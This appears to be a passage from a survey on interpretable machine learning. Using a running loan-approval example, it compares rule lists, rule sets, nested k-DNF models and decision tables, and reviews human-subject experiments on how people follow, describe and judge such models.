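When features are true or false, a model passes the test for a given k exactly when each of its two classes can be written as an "or" of "and" statements with at most k conditions each. The five reasons for the loan list have this form with k = 3, so the list passes. Cooper and colleagues also prove that such a model needs at most 2kᵏ different reasons to explain all its predictions. For k = 3 the limit is 54, and the loan list needs only five.

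They then prove that a family of models is interpretable in their sense exactly when all its members can be written as formulas below some fixed length. This supports the defenders of short lists, since rule lists fail as a family only because their length is unlimited. Lists with at most five rules before the default, each with two conditions, would count as interpretable because six features are always enough to explain any prediction.

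Cooper and colleagues propose a new kind of model, the nested k-DNF, whose structure guarantees short reasons. It arranges conditions in k rows of k. Each rule for the positive class may use conditions from several rows, but it has to take them from the left end of each row without gaps, and it can have at most k conditions in total. With k = 2, the rows could be:

- good income, low debt
- clean record, long job

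One possible model grants a loan to anyone who has a good income and low debt, or a clean record and long employment. The rule "low debt and long employment" would not be allowed, because it skips the first condition in each row (good income and a clean record).

A grant always has a reason with at most k features, since one rule is enough. A refusal can be explained by the leftmost false condition in each row that has one. Any rule that uses a false condition further right also uses the leftmost one, so these conditions make every rule fail, and there are at most k of them because there are only k rows. A decision tree for the same loan policy needs a depth of 4, even though no reason has more than two features. An ordinary list with two "grant" rules and a default expresses the policy just as well.

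Cooper and colleagues compared nested models with greedy decision trees of depth k on 11 datasets. With k = 3, the nested models provided their guarantee with little loss of accuracy, averaging about 81.5 per cent against 82.3 per cent for the trees. With k = 6, the trees averaged 87.1 per cent, while the nested models averaged 82.8 or 84.0 per cent, depending on which class the rules described. Some of that gap may come from the simple search used to build the nested models.

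### Must a readable list still be explained?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that a model is comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. People often cannot do this even for fairly small rule lists, so Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that programs should compute the reasons, as for any other model.

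One good reply is that the proofs concern lists of unlimited length, while Rudin recommends lists of about four rules. The experiments have a similar gap. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva considered testing methods that produce sparse lists, including CORELS, but left them out because they accept only true-or-false features and produce only "a couple of rules and a few literals in total", which made the models uninteresting for the study. But those are the lists that their defenders say need no explanation, and results for lists with up to 2,055 rules are little evidence about them.

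Another reply concerns how interpretability is defined. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva acknowledge that it has no accepted rigorous definition and choose to equate it with how succinctly a model's prediction can be justified. The extra facts in a hand-read reason make it longer but not false. Someone who wants to check a decision, or see which facts the lender never considers, can use the full list without finding an irreducible reason.

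This reply works less well for people who want to know what to change. The applicant with three missed payments, a low income and a new job can follow the list correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to change from the rule that fired. If the list has four rules, they can avoid this mistake by changing the number of missed payments and going through the list again. With hundreds of rules, trying combinations of changes by hand could take days.

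Solvers largely remove the computational problem. In the 2023 experiments, checking a reason for redundancy took a small fraction of a second per case, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this as a reason to keep using such models. But the need for a solver supports part of their argument, because these models were supposed to be understandable without a separate tool.

That tool is still very different from the surrogates Rudin criticises, because it works from the list itself and so gives exact reasons. Siala and colleagues found that Anchors, a program that explains any model's predictions with if-then rules, does not always do so. In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, some pairs of its rules, between 0.25 and 9.4 per cent, could apply to the same person and give opposite predictions. At least one rule in each of these pairs therefore does not guarantee its prediction. Sufficient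 reasons computed exactly from the same list can never conflict like this.

A reader can also check some of the tool's answers. If the answer is that a refused applicant would have got the loan with a higher income and a clean record, anyone can run the list with those changes. A claim that certain facts guarantee the refusal is harder to check, because it covers every possible applicant who shares them. A reader could check such a claim against the loan list's four rules in a minute, but with a list of 2,055 rules they would have to trust the solver or run another one.

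## What experiments with readers have found

Several experiments have measured what people can work out from a rule list, and the results depend heavily on the task. Following a model means applying it to one case to get the prediction, which is all an applicant has to do to check a refusal against the loan list. Describing a model means stating in general which cases get a given prediction, which a regulator needs in order to know what kind of people the lender refuses. Believing a model means accepting its rules as reasonable, and a doctor may ignore a rule that they can follow but don't believe.

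### Rule sets compared with rule lists

Critics of rule lists have most reason to cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, who tested their interpretable decision sets against Bayesian rule lists. Each of 47 students on a data mining course at Stanford saw either a rule set or a rule list learned from patient records covering six illnesses. The students answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two short descriptions of the patients the model predicted to have a particular illness.

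| Task | Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Average time, if correct | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Description | Average length, if correct | 31 words | 121 words |

The differences in accuracy were much larger than their standard errors, which were 1 to 2 percentage points for the true-or-false questions and 6 for the descriptions.

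In each true-or-false question, participants read a few facts about a patient and judged whether they could be "absolutely sure" that the patient had a certain illness. For example, if they read only that the patient smoked and had a respiratory illness, but the rule for lung cancer also required an age of at least 50, the answer would be no.

Answering such a question takes more than following the model, because the reader has only some of the facts. With the loan list, for example, someone told only that an applicant has a good income and little debt can't be sure the applicant will get a loan, because rule 1 comes first and might apply. The reader has to rule out every earlier rule that predicts something else. This is close to finding a sufficient reason, which Siala and colleagues consider beyond human decision-makers in general. The order of the rules would have caused the students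 much less trouble if they had received all the facts about a patient and only had to give the prediction.

The same questions may make rule sets look easier than they are. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example set, a patient can match both a rule for lung cancer and a rule for diabetes. The program then uses the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data. The printed rules do not include these scores, so a student who finds one matching rule can't be certain of the prediction.

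Two evaluators judged the descriptions independently and agreed on 89 per cent of them. The researchers left out the rest. A correct description had to cover every rule for the illness and account for the "else" statements. By that standard, "the lender refuses people in their first year in a job" describes the loan list wrongly, because it ignores rule 2. A correct description of a list often has to be longer, so the word counts partly reflect how much it has to cover. The times and lengths for lists also come from very few answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, only about seven descriptions of lists were correct.

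The two models differed in content as well as form. Different programs learned them, their rules tested different conditions, and the list had no rule for two of the six illnesses, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the word "else". A cleaner test would give both groups models that make identical predictions, such as the original loan list and the rewritten version with only "refuse" rules above the default.

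The students' mistakes suggest that "else" caused part of the difficulty. With both kinds of model, students often described one rule when several applied. Two other mistakes occurred only with lists. Students forgot that the earlier rules had to fail, or they described one illness by the absence of another, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression. These mistakes should be rarer with a two-class RIPPER list, which a reader can describe by joining its rules with "or".

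### Counting the conditions above a rule

Lakkaraju and colleagues also accounted for order when measuring rule length. For a rule set, they counted only each rule's own conditions, but for a rule list they added the conditions of all the rules above it. The three rules of the loan list have one, two and one conditions, so their lengths are 1, 3 and 4. The average is 2.7, compared with 1.3 when counting only each rule's own conditions.

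On the illness data, the average length was 8.5 for the Bayesian list and 3.2 for the rule set, but the list probably had far fewer written conditions. If its 11 rules were equally long, an average length of 8.5 works out to about 1.4 written conditions per rule, or roughly 16 in total. The rule set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions, or about 38 in total.

The published average for CBA, which also produces a list, does not fit the definition. It is 8.6 for 32 rules, but even if every rule had only one condition, the lengths would run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5. The figure for the Bayesian list is possible under the definition, but this error is a reason to treat it with some caution.

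The measure is reasonable for someone who wants to describe what a later rule does. It exaggerates the difficulty when the earlier rules predict the same class, because the reader then doesn't need to rule them out. The rewritten loan list has an average length of 3 when counted as a list and 1.7 when counted as a set, although its predictions are the same either way.

The measure counts the search for a matching rule in a list but not in a set, although someone following the model has to search in both. To reach rule 3 of a list, a reader may have to check all the conditions above it. A reader of a set also has to read past the rules that don't match, and may have to read the remaining ones to make sure none of them conflicts.

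### Making predictions by hand

In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) tested the simpler task of following a model. Sixty-six undergraduates, who had taken a machine-learning class for a few weeks and correctly answered a screening question about rules, used models to predict whether credit-card customers would default. Each student made two predictions with each of five models, each produced by a different learning program.

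Two of the programs produced unordered rule sets and came from Wang's own research. One of them, MARS, allows a condition to list several values of a feature. A single MARS rule can cover people who are married or divorced and live in any of four states, which would take eight ordinary rules. The other three programs were RIPPER, CBA and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists. On the credit-card data, their models had these average sizes:

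| Program | Conditions | Different features |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 |
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | 15 | 10 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 17 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 23 | 12 |
| CBA | 35 | 6 |

The students were most accurate with the two kinds of unordered set and least accurate with the Bayesian lists. They were fastest with MARS, taking less than half as long as with RIPPER or CBA, and next fastest with Bayesian Rule Sets, then the Bayesian lists. Speed therefore depended largely on model size, but accuracy did not, because the students did worst with the second smallest models, the Bayesian lists.

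Wang suggests that "else if" made the Bayesian lists harder to use than the unordered rules of the other four methods. This explanation is incomplete, because CBA also orders its rules and people did better with it. Each student also made only two predictions with each model. Still, the result counts against the assumption that anyone can apply a short list without mistakes, since these students had all the facts and only had to find the first rule that matched.

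People make mistakes with small decision trees too. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people recruited online to predict the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. To explain the network, they showed some participants a decision tree with two or three levels, some the weights of a linear model, and some a mixture. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory.

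The tree agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases, so a person who always followed it correctly would have been right on 90 per cent. With the tree in view, people were right on 79 per cent of the mushrooms and 75 per cent of the wines. Without it, they were right on 64 per cent of each, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. If rule lists are like trees in this respect, a lender's staff should keep the list in view rather than rely on memory.

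In a second task, participants had to change one feature of a case so that the network's prediction changed. For the wines, people with the tree succeeded 27 per cent of the time and people with the weights 44 per cent. For the mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly. These scores are partly due to the use of a surrogate. A participant could correctly move a wine across a threshold in the tree and still fail, because the network's boundary was somewhere else. If the tree itself had made the predictions, the same change would have worked whenever it led to a leaf with the other class.

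Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple test of whether they understood the explanations, so nearly half of those who started never reached the main experiment. A lender can't screen its applicants this way, so ordinary people would probably do worse than these results suggest.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a rule set hard to use. They wrote the rules themselves so that they could change one property at a time. The rules concerned the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and kept between 52 and 70 in each, excluding the others mainly because they failed the practice questions.

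They varied the number of lines from 2 to 10, the number of items in each rule's then-part, the number of times a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. In the loan example, a new concept would be a line defining "sound finances" as an income of at least 40,000 and a debt under 10,000, which later rules could use. The table shows how much longer readers took, on average, with each addition, with separate figures for the food and medical versions.

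| Addition | Extra seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more item in each then-part | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 and 1.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, the two kinds of length in only one, and repetition in neither. A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines.

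Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's full definition appeared inside each rule that used it than when the concept had a name and a separate definition. They had expected the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that separate definitions make it harder to scan the rules for the relevant facts.

A developer who wants a usable model may therefore gain more by avoiding unfamiliar concepts than by cutting a few rules. New concepts can still be worthwhile. The earlier policy of refusing anyone whose debt exceeds their income took one rule with the feature "debt minus income" and 49 rules without it. If each line takes about a second, removing 48 of them would save far more time than the six seconds the concept adds. That calculation extrapolates well beyond the ten lines that the researchers tested, and a real lender would probably know the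 concept already.

None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. Some questions asked for a prediction, while what-if questions asked whether the result would change if one fact were different. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction question in the medical version and less than a fifth in the food version. People also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions. This supports the concern that people who can follow a model may still have trouble working out what would change its prediction.

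The experiments used rule sets, so they may underestimate how much harder a rule list becomes to understand as rules are added. In a list, each new rule can also change when the later ones apply.

### Tables and columns

The same logic can be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in one formula. They measured people's accuracy, speed and confidence in solving problems with each form. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

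A decision table gives each test its own column and writes out the combinations of results. The loan list becomes:

| 2 or more missed payments | Income at least 40,000 and debt under 10,000 | Job under a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Any | Grant |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Grant |

Exactly one row matches each applicant, so the rows can go in any order. The table contains the same four outcomes as the list, but the third row includes the condition that the first two rules must have failed, so a reader no longer has to remember what "else" implies. With many features, such a table can become very wide, or very long if the researchers have to split the combinations further.

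Part of the advantage may come from the columns. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested this in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*. They recruited 338 people online and analysed data from 303. All participants saw the same 18 rules about disease risk, each with up to three conditions. One group saw the rules as ordinary text, while the other three saw them with each feature in its own column, using words, graphics or both.

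In the first task, people looked for the rules that matched a person with a certain feature value and named the most common prediction among them. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with columns. In the second task, they looked at the rules with a certain prediction and named the most common value of a feature. This took about 40 seconds without columns, and columns saved 7 seconds when the conditions were in words and 11 when they were in graphics. Accuracy hardly changed in either task. Most of the benefit therefore came from alignment, which a developer can add without changing the model.

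In these tasks, people searched and compared rules rather than making predictions, so the time saved might be smaller when checking one loan application. Yuan and colleagues also sorted the rules by their predictions, which doesn't affect what a rule set predicts but could change what a rule list predicts. Using columns doesn't change a list's predictions as long as the rows stay in order.

In a pilot study, the rules used familiar features such as age and body mass index, and participants could answer by intuition without paying much attention to the rules. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues replaced the feature names with names of minerals. Readers of a real medical model know what the features mean, so they may appear to understand the model when they are only reporting what they already believe.

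### Why people believe a rule

Readers do not always find short rules more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes a 1993 study in which Kononenko found that medical experts rejected learned rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that showed the weight of every feature. In a 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students favoured larger models for judging labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about, but smaller ones for prescribing contact lenses.

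Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim ran five experiments, with 390 people recruited online and 2,958 judgments. In the first, participants saw pairs of rules and said which was more plausible. The rules in a pair were usually about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases, but one was longer. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the other if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

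The researchers measured the relation between a rule's length and its plausibility with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the longer rule always seems more plausible.

| Topic | Judgments | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant. Participants never showed a significant preference for the shorter rules.

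Some people may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In "friends and colleagues came to the party", the word joins two groups, whereas in a rule it means that both conditions must hold. In a second experiment, the researchers added quiz questions to exclude people who made this mistake. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for the questions on cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for those on mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. People who misread "and" would also make mistakes when following a model.

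Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim connect the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda, and 85 per cent consider it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule is not always a fallacy. If a lender refuses everyone in a new job, it also refuses everyone in a new job with a low income, so the longer rule is at least as likely to be true. The preference is harder to defend in these experiments, where the longer rule was usually no more accurate.

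In a third experiment, people saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They tended to prefer rules with a higher share of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. One pair contained a rule that was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent, and another that was right for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. The second percentage is much less certain because it comes from so few films. Readers of a rule list can also overlook this difference in certainty if they see only percentages or ignore the counts beside them.

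People also found a rule more plausible if it contained at least one condition that other participants had rated as highly relevant. In earlier work by Paulheim, people trusted rules more when the conditions were about the same subject. For example, they would more readily accept that a city has a high quality of life because it is a European capital of culture with many book publishers than because it is a European capital of culture where many airlines were founded.

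A program that only shortens its rules may therefore produce a list that people can follow easily but don't believe. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen showed in 2014 that a program can favour conditions with related meanings without losing much accuracy, if there are enough features to choose from. Favouring related conditions could help a hospital choose between several lists that are about equally accurate. It could also make a false pattern more convincing, and these experiments don't show that people became better at telling good rules from bad ones.

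### Tests with professionals

Nearly all of these participants were students or people recruited online. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested rule lists with domain experts or in real decisions. The closest is the survey in *How Simple Can It Get?*, which included 14 people with a background in finance or risk and 20 researchers in AI. They compared four versions of a model for predicting loan defaults and another for detecting fraud:

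- an equation that multiplies powers of the features
- a "directional rule", which says to predict default when some features are high and others low
- a scorecard that gives points for each condition
- a tally that counts how many conditions hold

Whichever version people saw, 92 to 100 per cent of their answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. They rated the three simpler versions as easier to understand than the equation. When asked which they would use in practice, the finance group chose the directional rule in 57 per cent of cases and one of the two points systems in 29 per cent. The AI researchers chose a points system in 72 per cent of cases and the directional rule in 18 per cent.

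The respondents did not know how accurate the versions were. On the loan data, the equation scored 0.89 and the directional rule 0.64, on a measure where guessing gives 0.10. The scorecard scored only 0.33 and the tally 0.30, so the AI researchers mostly chose versions that were much worse at finding defaults. The finance group's favourite reads like an if-then rule, but the program calculates a score from the exact value of every feature, and the text gives no thresholds for "high" and "low". A loan officer could see whether each feature raises or lowers the score but could not work out an applicant's prediction by hand.
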